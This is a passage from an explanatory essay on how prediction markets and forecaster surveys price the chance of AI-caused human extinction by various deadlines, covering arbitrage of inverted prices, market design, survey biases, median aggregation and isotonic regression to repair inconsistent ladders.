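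None of this applies to AI extinction yet, since neither exchange appears to offer a contract on it. Manifold has experimented with a different remedy, lending traders mana while their own is tied up in a bet. If the site lent Ana 90% of her stake, interest-free until the contract resolved, the top of her band would fall from 12% to about 2% for 2030, and from 94% to 63% for 2100. Loans also add risk, because a trader who stakes the borrowed mana on something else can lose both bets and still owe the loan. Manifold might also withdraw the loan next year, so a trader waiting for 2100 can't rely on keeping it until then.

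The cost of tying up money until an extinction market resolves keeps some sceptics from betting NO. This partly offsets the lack of buyers for YES shares, which can't pay out. Interest or loans would mostly help the sceptics, bringing more of them in and pushing the price down, whether or not they are right.

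## Why do traders not correct prices that are out of order?

A long wait also makes the trade that should keep a deadline ladder in order less attractive. In that trade, a trader buys YES on the later date and NO on the earlier one. This is arbitrage, a trade that cannot lose and may gain because two prices are inconsistent.

Suppose that in January 2027 extinction before 2030 is priced at 13% and extinction before 2100 at 12%. Buying "yes" on 2100 for 12 cents and "no" on 2030 for 87 cents costs 99 cents, and the guaranteed dollar arrives in 2030. That is a gain of 1% over three years, or about a third of a percent a year.

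### What the trade earns

If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in 2030 is worth only 89 cents today, so the trade for a guaranteed dollar is worth making only if the inversion is more than 11 points. In general, if a dollar at the early deadline is worth d today, the inversion has to be larger than 1 − d.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, estimated the return traders demand for waiting. They took Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week, excluded those that later reversed sharply, and looked at the highest remaining prices for each length of wait. The outcomes of these contracts were least in doubt, so most of the gap between their price and a dollar should be compensation for the delay. That compensation averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how many of the top prices they counted.

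Near-certain contracts tended to look more underpriced the longer they had to run, and correcting for these rates removed 48% to 88% of that tendency. Some doubt about the outcomes probably remained, which would make the estimated rates too high.

A pair of shares that is sure to pay a dollar is also a near-certain claim. If traders want the same return on it, an inversion in a 2030 contract could reach 9 points at the lower rate, or 18 at the higher one, before anyone would buy the pair. A Manifold trader who can make 50% a year on other bets would want an inversion of 70 points.

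The trade can earn more than its guaranteed return, because if humanity reaches 2030, the trader still owns the YES share for 2100. If that share still sells for 12 cents, the trader gets $1.12 in total, a return of 4.2% a year. If it sells for 5 cents, the return is about 2% a year. The share has to sell for at least 11.4 cents for the trade to return 4% a year. The trader can count on the dollar, but whether the trade beats a savings account depends on how worried other people are in 2030.

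The trader might also sell the pair early. If the price for 2030 fell to 11% within a month and the price for 2100 stayed at 12%, the pair would sell for $1.01, a gain of 2%. But other traders would have to correct the inversion, and they would face the same poor guaranteed return.

### When half of the trade fails

Nobody could collect on the late YES share after extinction, so someone who cares only about money they can spend would do better to buy the NO share alone. It costs 87 cents and pays a dollar if humanity survives, a return of 4.8% a year.

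If enough people do this, the price for 2030 falls below the price for 2100 and the inversion disappears, even though nobody has compared the two dates. A ladder like the one that starts with Randall's contract can be in the right order only because sceptics don't want to wait decades for their money.

Cancellation is a problem even in disasters that leave people alive to collect. The table shows what the trader gets back from the 99-cent pair if one contract resolves N/A and the site refunds it.

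| Cancelled contract | Event before the early date | Event between the dates | No event by the late date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early date | $1.87 | $1.87 | $0.87 |
| Late date | $0.12 | $1.12 | $1.12 |

If the creator cancels the early contract and the event never happens, the trader loses 12 cents instead of making one. If the trader is sure the event won't happen and ignores resale, a one-in-13 chance of cancellation reduces the expected profit to zero.

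The prices in the example are close to the early 2025 prices of Yudkowsky's contract and the later-dated ones. But he plans to cancel his contract in 2027, which would return the trader's 87 cents without profit, whatever has happened. The trader would be left with only a YES share for 2100 that cost 12 cents.

Small differences in wording can also remove the guarantee. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes two contracts on the highest temperature in New York. Kalshi's used the weather station in Central Park, and Polymarket's used the one at LaGuardia Airport, which often records a different temperature.

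The same paper examines the 2024 presidential election. Polymarket settled its contract on Trump when the television networks called the race, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Anyone inaugurated has normally been declared the winner first, so buying YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi looked certain to pay at least a dollar in total. But both shares would have paid nothing if the networks had declared Trump the loser and he had taken office anyway.

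### How much a small market can pay

On Manifold, the trader's own purchases also close the gap. Suppose the pools for 2030 and 2100 each hold 100 YES and 100 NO shares, and ignore trading fees. Buying NO on 2030 lowers its price from 13%, and buying YES on 2100 raises its price from 12%. By the time the prices meet at 12.5%, the trader has spent about 4.55 mana on 4.57 pairs, each made up of one NO share on 2030 and one YES share on 2100. The guaranteed profit is about 0.02 mana, or a fiftieth of a cent, paid in 2030.

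A much larger inversion would not have been much more profitable. If the 20-point gap between the two contracts on 10,000 deaths had been open to traders in April 2025, the first pair would have earned a guaranteed 6.2% a year. But in pools of the same size as before, a trader could have bought only about 39 pairs before the two prices became equal. Those pairs would have cost 35 mana in total and guaranteed a profit of 4 mana, or 2.9% a year.

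By the same calculations, a trader who doesn't care about profit could remove the one-point inversion for less than 5 mana. If the inversion lasts, the most likely reason is that nobody has noticed it or thought it worth the small effort of correcting.

Studies of real-money exchanges usually leave out opportunities this small. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) counted a mismatch between basketball contracts only if a trader could buy more than $10 worth of the scarcer share at the quoted price. Both Manifold trades would fall short of that, since the larger one involves only about 35 cents.

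When few people trade on an order book, the last visible price may be old, as *Price Discovery at the Boundary of Contractual Decidability* (2026) notes in a study of Kalshi. An inversion between two old prices may vanish as soon as someone tries to trade on it. On Manifold the bot will always trade, so traders can profit from an inversion, even if only slightly.

### What traders do when real money is at stake

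Traders do profit from contradictory prices on Polymarket, but very little of that profit seems to come from comparing separate markets. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo et al., 2025) examined markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025 and put the total arbitrage profit at $39.6 million. About $10.6 million came from buying or selling both sides of one contract when their prices didn't sum to a dollar. Another $29 million came from markets with several possible outcomes, such as the candidates in an election, where the prices of all the outcomes should also sum to a dollar.

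Traders made only about $95,000 from trades between separate but linked markets, a quarter of one percent of the total. To find linked markets, the researchers used an AI model to screen 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections, then checked the most promising ones by hand. Only 13 pairs met their definition of linked. The opportunities mostly appeared when few people were trading, and the largest possible profit on each averaged about $100.

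The study compared only markets with the same end date, which excluded deadline ladders. The $95,000 is therefore not direct evidence about inversions between dates, but it suggests that traders make most of their profits on contracts that an exchange has already grouped together.

*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the wait. It studies Polymarket markets in which exactly one of several outcomes wins. With three candidates, a NO share on A and a NO share on B together pay $1 if A or B wins, and $2 if C wins. A dollar in cash plus a YES share on C pays the same. Polymarket lets traders exchange the two NO shares for the dollar and the YES share immediately, but it doesn't offer the reverse exchange.

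Traders can profit from underpriced NO shares within seconds, but to profit from underpriced YES shares they have to buy one for every outcome and wait for the result.

One of the two kinds of mispricing was far more common than the other. In order books sampled between April 14 and May 19, 2026, the researchers found 2,098 episodes in which YES shares were too cheap and 36 in which NO shares were. In trading records that run mostly to the end of 2025, they attributed $1.086 million of profit to conversion and $32,283 to buying a complete set and holding it until the result.

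The exact profit from conversion is uncertain because traders often kept some of the YES shares they received, and the researchers had to estimate their value. They also excluded $381,748 that three accounts made in seven minutes, which looked more like coordinated transfers than ordinary trading. Neither the estimates nor the exclusion could plausibly explain a ratio of more than 30 to one.

Using a stricter method, Gebele and colleagues also find a far smaller total than Saguillo and colleagues, at $291,424 for markets that closed in the same twelve months. They count a conversion only if the trader bought the shares no more than about ten seconds earlier, and a complete set only if the trader assembled it within ten minutes. The earlier study grouped each user's trades over about an hour and estimated the cost of any missing shares.

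They leave out profits from the two sides of a single contract, because Polymarket treats these as one order book. In a week of recorded data from May 2026, the two sides matched exactly apart from 20 isolated errors in the data feed. The $39.6 million may therefore include a good deal of trading that wasn't arbitrage.

An inversion between deadlines is like the case of the cheap YES shares, because the trader has to hold both shares until at least the early deadline. That is usually weeks or months away on Polymarket, but more than three years away for extinction before 2030.

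Price gaps can also last between exchanges, because a trader cannot cancel a position on one site against a position on another. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility*, Gebele and Matthes matched contracts across ten real-money platforms, using data up to August 2025. About 6% of 102,275 events had an equivalent or logically linked contract elsewhere. Even among the most heavily traded matches, prices were typically off by 2% to 4% after trading costs. Before election night in 2024, the gap between the Polymarket and Kalshi contracts on Trump averaged about 3 cents and sometimes stayed as high as 7.

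Some of these gaps were large enough to be worth closing. In a simulation that started in 2022, a trader who always took the match with the highest yearly return and held it until it settled made 15 trades and gained about 1,219% in 800 days. But a simulated trader faces no risk of an exchange failing or a result being disputed, and may be able to buy more at the quoted price than a real one could. The best opportunities also tended to be close to settlement, while a contract on 2100 is decades away from it.

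The 0.6% rate of inversions that Fan and colleagues found in Polymarket's own ladders is consistent with this explanation. An inversion of two points guarantees a return of about 2% over a one-month wait, equivalent to 27% a year, but only 0.7% a year over a three-year wait. Polymarket also often lists all the deadlines for a question on one page, which makes contradictions easy to see. The ladders in the study averaged about 6,000 trades per contract.

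The low rate is partly due to the data selection, which included a contract's price only if someone had traded the contract in the previous three days. Manifold's less-traded contracts would often fail that test, and inversions seem most likely to last in such contracts.

### Designs that keep the dates in order

An exchange can make inversions impossible, so nobody has to be paid to correct them. The simplest way is to replace the separate markets for each deadline with one market on exclusive date ranges, as Yaqubali's multiple-choice contract does. The prices of the ranges still have to sum to a dollar, which an order book doesn't guarantee. Saguillo and colleagues found at least one arbitrage opportunity in 662 of Polymarket's 1,578 markets with several outcomes.

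An exchange could also keep the ladder and let traders convert between its contracts. It could accept a NO share on 2030 and a YES share on 2100, and return their equivalent, a dollar and a share in "between 2030 and 2100". At YES prices of 13% and 12%, a trader would pay 99 cents for the pair, get a dollar back the same day and keep the extra share, so the inversion would probably not last long.

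If a customer's positions in certain linked contracts guarantee a minimum payout, Kalshi releases that amount early, according to Gebele and colleagues. The customer may then be less free to sell the positions. On Polymarket, the same researchers built a working prototype of the missing conversion from YES shares to NO shares. It needs a fixed list of outcomes, because converting a placeholder for a candidate who doesn't exist would create money from nothing.

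Robin Hanson proposed a more general solution in "Combinatorial Information Market Design" (2003). In a combinatorial market, one market maker prices every possible combination of outcomes, and a bet on any statement is a bet on all the combinations that make it true. With Hanson's logarithmic rule, the price of outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ / b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ / b)

where qᵢ is the number of shares sold on that outcome and b sets the liquidity. The prices always sum to 1. There is also a limit to what the market maker can lose, which is b × ln(n) if it starts with equal prices on n outcomes.

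Suppose the market gives 5% to extinction before 2030, 4% to 2030–2059, 3% to 2060–2099 and 88% to no extinction before 2100. A trader then buys shares in the first range until its price reaches 10%. The other three prices fall in proportion, and the prices for the deadlines change as follows.

| Deadline | Before the purchase | After it, one combined market | After it, separate pools |
|---|---|---|---|
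| 2030 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 2060 | 9% | 13.8% | 9% |
| 2100 | 12% | 16.6% | 12% |

The separate pools now have an inversion between 2030 and 2060, but the combined market doesn't. In the combined market, someone worried only about later dates can buy the later ranges and sell "no extinction before 2100" in amounts that leave the price for 2030 unchanged.

Combinatorial markets become hard to run when they cover many questions, because 30 yes-or-no questions have over a billion combinations of answers. A ladder avoids this problem, since five deadlines allow only six outcomes. Combination bets grew from 3% to 22% of trading volume on Kalshi, according to a Sportico report cited in *LOPMM* (2026). But outside firms quote a price for each combination on request, so these bets don't link the prices as Hanson's market maker would.

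None of these designs gives anyone a reason to buy extinction shares and hold them to the end, and prices that are consistent with each other can still be badly wrong. Date ranges can add to the error. If the true chance of extinction is 0.2% in each of seven ranges before 2100, but traders leave each range at 2% because small errors aren't worth correcting, the total price for extinction before 2100 is 14% when it should be 1.4%.

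A combined market also spreads mistakes. If the trader who pushed 2030 up to 10% was wrong, the market maker has raised the prices for 2060 and 2100 as well. In the separate pools, the later prices would have stayed at 9% and 12%, and the inversion would have shown that at least one price was wrong.

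## Do forecasters who do not trade keep the dates in order?

Survey respondents have no money tied up until 2100 and hold no YES shares that become worthless if everyone dies. If they also give later dates lower probabilities than earlier ones, or give nearly the same probability for 2060 and 2150, then payoffs and the cost of waiting cannot fully explain Manifold's prices.

### The tournament of 2022

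The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, and 89 experts on AI and other threats. Participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them over four stages, according to an account of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

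The institute could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will forecast. The forecasters therefore had something at stake, but their rewards didn't depend on humanity's survival or take decades to arrive.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
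| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The probabilities in every row rise with the date, and extinction is always less likely than catastrophe, as it should be.

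The forecasters' curves also rise substantially for later dates. Superforecasters put 8% of the century's extinction risk before 2050, and the experts put 37% there. Manifold's nearly equal prices for 2060 and 2150 imply that more than nine-tenths of the risk through 2150 comes before 2060. The superforecasters' estimates of yearly risk rise from about 0.0015% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.007% in the second half of the century, while the experts' fall only from 0.054% to 0.039%.

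After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that can cheaply replace all human labor) arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, and the experts' was 6% and 7%. The experts' answers seem to fit a single critical period better, while the superforecasters expected most of the danger to come after 2100.

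Not everyone kept the dates in order. One participant later recalled seeing people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. Such mistakes don't show up in a median if they are rare.

The answers about AGI fit together less well than the answers about dates. Among the superforecasters who took the follow-up survey, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Both can be right only if the chance of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. But *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, estimates from the results that superforecasters gave AGI by 2100 a chance of about 80%. Nearly three-quarters of that probability would have to fall in the last 30 years of the century. The two questions defined AGI differently, so the answers don't necessarily contradict each other, but forecasts can be in the right order by date and still be hard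 to reconcile.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. The paper suggests that people look more freely for evidence that supports their views when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. If so, the curves rise between 2030 and 2100 partly because forecasters worry less about being proved wrong on distant dates, which is another reason to be careful with the curves' shape.

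The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so the near-term results don't show which group to trust. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, which is some reason to think their forecasts for 2030 were too low.

### Newer forecasts

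In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a different panel about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid, at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. These figures are in order and rise with each later date. The lower figures for slow progress are also in order. The implied yearly risk under rapid progress is about 0.21% from 2030 to 2050 and half that from 2050 to 2100.

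The 10% estimate for 2100 is conditional on rapid progress, yet it is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave for the same event in 2022 without that condition. AI improved enormously between the two surveys, so the experts are unlikely to have become less worried. The 2022 figure comes from only 30 people, and a different choice of experts could easily explain the gap.

The 2026 panel also considered a much smaller event, an AI incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying each of these by 62% gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Asking first whether an event will happen and then when makes it hard for forecasters to give an earlier date a higher probability than a later one, because they have to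 place the dates on a single timeline.

Some forecasts for 2100 are much higher, but they usually cover a broader event than extinction. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Disempowerment means that AI would be in charge, though everyone might still be alive. One respondent put extinction alone below 10%. Most of the respondents had chosen to work on these risks because they thought them serious. They answered for only one deadline, so their forecasts can't be checked for order.

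Forecasts of the same event can vary widely depending on who is asked. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked through their differences. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Jhrosenberg explains that this event included a collapse from which humanity never recovers, for example with fewer than a million people alive for a million years. The median of a crowd drawn from both groups would depend mainly on how many people came from each.

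### One deadline at a time

The tournament's participants forecast all three dates, so they could compare their own answers. People are much worse at keeping forecasts for different dates in order when they see only one date.

*Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes a test that Daniel Kahneman suggested and Tetlock's colleague Barbara Mellers ran. Some forecasters estimated the chance that the Assad regime in Syria would fall within three months, and others estimated the chance for six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. If the risk were constant, a 40% chance over three months would imply 64% over six.

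Kahneman expected this. People imagine the regime falling and judge how plausible the story seems, so the length of the period barely affects their answer. Superforecasters did better, giving 15% for three months and 24% for six. At a constant risk, 15% for three months would imply 28% for six.

The ordinary forecasters in this test were not trading and did not have to wait decades for a payout, but they produced the same flat pattern as Manifold's distant contracts. A trader who opens the page for 2150 may simply answer whether AI will wipe out humanity, paying little attention to the date, and another trader may do the same on the page for 2060.

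This makes the comparison with the tournament harder to interpret. Its forecasters had different incentives from Manifold's traders, but they also saw the dates together, so the layout of the questions could explain their rising curves as much as the absence of a market could.

### Splitting an event into parts

People also tend to give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about causes of death in the United States for their 1994 paper on "support theory". On average, the students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Naming heart disease brings to mind cases that people overlook when they think about "natural causes".

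The same thing may be happening in surveys about AI. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 16% chance by 2031 to a single AI-driven event with a far lower death threshold.

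Splitting is probably only part of the reason for this gap. The two groups had different members, the 24 risks overlap, and some of the losses might build up gradually instead of coming from one event. But an expert who rates 24 risks separately has 24 chances to guess slightly too high. Splitting the answer into date ranges might have a similar effect in Manifold's multiple-choice contract on a million deaths.

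Naming a mechanism can raise a forecast as well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Others gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI. Loss of control is one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first.

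Dates from the same survey are inconsistent too. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't reach a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable until 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it would be possible to automate every occupation. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes both results as signs that the experts weren't thinking carefully. But many of them probably did think about the questions, and pictured a different future for each. "Every occupation" brings to mind surgeons, priests and professional athletes, while "every task" may suggest something closer to a benchmark.

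The way a survey asks for an answer can matter even more than how it describes the event. In surveys of the public connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another. The second version asked for odds instead of a percentage and gave different examples, so it isn't clear which change caused the difference.

### Metaculus' conflicting figures

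Metaculus has several questions that relate to extinction before 2100, written by different people and answered by different groups of forecasters. The latest forecasts come from copies of its pages saved in the second half of 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause before 2100 | 1% | about 1,700 |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 |
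| Humans extinct five years after AGI | 2% | 142 |
| Population falls at least 10% within five years, by 2100 | 35% | 398 |
| If such a catastrophe happens, AI is the cause | 27% | 433 |
| If an AI catastrophe happens, it reduces the population by at least 95% | 22% | – |

In the first two rows, the forecast for AI (2%) is higher than the forecast for all causes together (1%), but the questions have different thresholds. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) requires extinction, while *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) allows thousands of survivors. For exactly 1% and 2% to be consistent, at least half of the cases in which AI reduces humanity below 5,000 would have to leave somebody alive in 2100. That seems like a lot, but Metaculus shows these forecasts as whole percentages, and both could be close to 1.5%.

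The first row is harder to reconcile with the third. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) covers only the five years after AGI arrives. If AGI is almost certain to arrive before 2095, nearly all of that 2% should count towards extinction before 2100, but the forecast for 2100 is 1%. Rounding could just about explain this gap too, but only if the chance of extinction from anything else this century was almost zero.

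The last three rows belong to the Ragnarök series, a set of questions about global catastrophes. The first question is *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), and later ones cover causes and severity. Multiplying 35%, 27% and 22% gives a chance of about 2.1% that an AI catastrophe kills nearly everyone.

A 95% fall would still leave about 400 million people. On another Metaculus question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling that low. If the same chance applied after a fall caused by AI, the implied chance of extinction by AI would be about 0.5%, which is within the 1% for all causes. AI might be more likely than a war or a pandemic to kill the survivors, but even if half of these AI disasters ended in extinction, the chance of extinction by AI would be about 1%.

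The contradiction used to be much larger. When *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compared the figures, the forecast for extinction before 2100 was 0.3%, while the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of losing at least 95% of the population. The different wording partly explains this gap too, but if both figures were right, at most one in 40 of these near-extinctions could end in actual extinction, which is very hard to reconcile with 22%.

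Much of the instability comes from the severity question. Its forecast was 65% in an October 2024 copy of the site, 45% that December and 22% in August 2025. With the other two figures held at their 2025 values, that fall would have cut the implied risk of near-extinction by AI from about 6% to 2%. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), the December forecast of 45% had a range of 13% to 86%. When opinions are that spread out, a fairly small change in who has answered can move the median a lot.

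Metaculus and the tournament both asked about a 10% fall in population by 2100, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of who was forecasting. Metaculus' forecasters gave 35% and the superforecasters 9%, a gap that must come mainly from the forecasters. Both groups gave 1% for extinction from all causes. Metaculus' forecasters therefore expect about one in 35 such population falls to end in extinction, while the superforecasters expect about one in nine.

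Payoffs may affect Metaculus a little, even though nobody trades there. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes a forecaster, Linch, who says some people have joked about forecasting low on extinction questions because they won't get a score if everyone is dead. Someone who cared only about their score would forecast a near-zero chance of extinction, for the same reason that a trader won't buy YES.

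### Coherent people, incoherent crowds

Suppose five people each give a 10% chance of extinction before 2030, and five others each give a 2% chance of extinction before 2100. The median is higher for the earlier date, although nobody has contradicted themselves. If the first group had also answered for 2100, they might have given 20%.

The median forecast for a later date can't be lower than the median for an earlier one if the same people answer both questions and each keeps their own dates in order. Each person's forecast for 2100 is then at least as high as their forecast for 2030, so the median must be too. This is a good reason to expect the tournament's medians to rise with later dates. Disagreement between Metaculus' questions is less surprising because, as a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* notes, different people forecast each question in the Ragnarök series.

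Even when the same people answer every question, the problem remains if a reader multiplies the median answers, as with the Ragnarök questions. Three forecasters might all put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing nearly everyone at 0.8%, but for different reasons.

| Forecaster | Catastrophe happens | AI causes it | It kills nearly everyone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 40% | 40% | 5% | 0.8% |
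| Dev | 40% | 5% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Eli | 5% | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Median | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.8% |

The median of the three forecasters' products is 0.8%, but the product of the column medians is 6.4%, eight times what any of them believes. The second figure is higher because each forecaster doubts a different part of the story, and taking the median of each column discards all three doubts.

The medians for separate causes of extinction don't sum to the median for the total either. In the tournament, the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.012% from engineered and natural pathogens, and 0.0043% from causes such as asteroids. These sum to about 0.47%, but the same group's median for the total was 1%. When a single person splits an event into parts, their estimates for the parts usually sum to more than their estimate for the whole.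 Some of the gap here may come from causes that aren't on the list. It can also arise if each forecaster worries mainly about one danger and they worry about different ones, because the median for each danger can then be low even though everyone's total is high.

An average avoids the problem with addition. If the same people give coherent probabilities for every part and for the whole, their average probabilities for the parts will sum to their average for the whole, and the dates will stay in order. But a few very worried people can dominate an average. If nine people say 0.1% and one says 50%, the average is about 5%, which none of them believes.

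### Language models

A language model that forecasts without trading has no mana to lock up and no winnings that extinction would make worthless. The same model also answers every question, so contradictions between its answers don't come from comparing different crowds.

Models have still put dates in the wrong order. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict sports records in different future years. A record for the fastest time can only stay the same or fall, but some of GPT-4's predictions fell and then rose. The model answered the question for each year separately, much as traders on Manifold see one deadline at a time.

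Paleka and other colleagues later turned this kind of test into a score, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They treat a model's forecasts as prices and measure how much a trader could make from a Dutch book against the model. The score can be computed immediately, before anyone knows how accurate the forecasts are.

Models whose forecasts had fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate. The models in both papers are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

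## What can a reader learn from a set of these prices?

A reader can learn something from a handful of Manifold prices for AI extinction, but should read the contracts before doing any arithmetic. The reader could average the prices or fit a curve to them even if they cover different events and different dates, and one comes from a contract that its creator means to cancel.

In early 2025, the two contracts for 2030 stood at 5% and 13%, and those for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 each stood between 12% and 13%.

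### Which prices belong together

A reader can first check the wording to see whether the contracts cover the same event. All six are about whether AI will wipe out humanity, so their prices can be compared across dates. A contract on a million deaths would not fit this comparison because it covers a different event, and one on extinction if superintelligence arrives by 2030 would not fit because it adds a condition.

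The next step is to check how and when each contract resolves. Yudkowsky plans to cancel his contract in 2027, so its 13% has to be left out of the set of prices by date. It is still useful as a separate figure because it gives some idea of what a more worried audience thinks. Randall's 5% becomes the price for 2030.

All the prices should also come from about the same time, which rules out the 14% that Accrue showed for 2100 in June 2026.

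The number of traders is usually a better guide than the volume, because a few accounts can produce a lot of volume. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the traded shares in the Polymarket contracts they studied as wash trades, in which accounts trade back and forth without changing what they hold. Real volume doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Asterisk found that heavier trading on Kalshi and Polymarket went with more accurate prices only in contracts that lasted 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of its sample. Extinction contracts last much longer than that, so volume may be a good sign for them. However, Asterisk couldn't compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold because they had too few questions in common.

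### How much room the wait leaves

A reader can next work out the no-trade band around each price, which is the range of beliefs that would give a trader no reason to buy either side. The table assumes the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere and was looking at the prices in early 2025.

| Deadline | YES price | Value then of a dollar at the deadline | Beliefs that give no reason to trade |
|---|---|---|---|
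| 2030 | 5% | 82 cents | 0% to 6% |
| 2060 | 12% | 25 cents | 0% to 47% |
| 2080 | 12% | 12 cents | any |
| 2150 | 13% | 0.7 cents | any |

A NO share for 2030 cost 95 cents, but even someone certain of survival would have valued it at only 82 cents. For 2080 and later, no belief about extinction makes a trade worthwhile. Even someone certain of extinction by 2080 and of being paid would have valued a YES share at slightly less than its price of 12 cents. The ranges of belief consistent with these prices are, if anything, too narrow, because they assume that YES holders can collect.

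A reader can still learn something from prices for dates after 2030, because many Manifold users trade without working out a yearly return, and their opinions affect the price. But the band removes the usual reason for trusting a market over a poll, which is that anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price.

### Repairing an inversion

If a later deadline still has a lower price than an earlier one, the reader needs some way to put the ladder in order. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve that lies closest to the prices. With prices p₁ to pₙ in order of deadline, it chooses f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … ≤ fₙ to minimize

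Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − fᵢ)²

The reader can use the weights w to give some prices more influence than others. If the price is 13% for an earlier date and 12% for a later one, and both have the same weight, the closest permitted curve is 12.5% at both dates. If the earlier price has nine times the weight, perhaps because nine times as many people traded it, the curve is 12.9% at both dates.

For a longer ladder, work from the earliest date to the latest. Whenever a price is lower than the one before it, replace both with their average, then check whether the new average is lower than whatever comes before it. With equal weights, prices of 5%, 13%, 12%, 11% and 14% change as follows:

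1. 13% and 12% are out of order, so both become 12.5%.
2. The next price, 11%, is lower than 12.5%. All three of the original prices go into one average, which is 12%.
3. 5% is below 12% and 14% is above it, so the repair is finished. The ladder now reads 5%, 12%, 12%, 12%, 14%.

The true probabilities can't fall as the deadline gets later. For any probabilities that meet this condition, the repaired prices have a total squared error no larger than that of the original prices. But the improvement can be tiny, and a price that was right can become wrong. Suppose the true risks are 5% by 2030 and 12% by 2100, and the prices are 13% and 12%. The repair changes both prices to 12.5%, which is closer to the truth for 2030 but further from it for 2100.

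It also hides the mistake, because a reader who sees only 12.5% and 12.5% can't tell that the original prices contradicted each other, or which one was wrong. The equal prices make it look as if traders believed all the danger comes before the first date, although perhaps none of them did.

The contracts on an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people stood at 56% for 2029 and 36% for 2040, some weeks apart. Isotonic regression would average them to 46% for both dates, which leaves no chance of a first such disaster in the eleven years between. The 56% was probably the mistake, so it would be better to drop it and say only that the chance by 2029 is between zero and 36%. Averaging makes sense when the errors are small and nothing indicates which price is wrong.

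Without Yudkowsky's contract, the extinction prices need almost no correction. The four later prices are within a percentage point of each other, so putting them in order would change each by less than a point. A reader who kept his 13% for 2030 would have averaged it with the 12% for 2060, getting 12.5% for both dates, and might have concluded that traders expected no danger after 2030.

### Do traders believe the curve?

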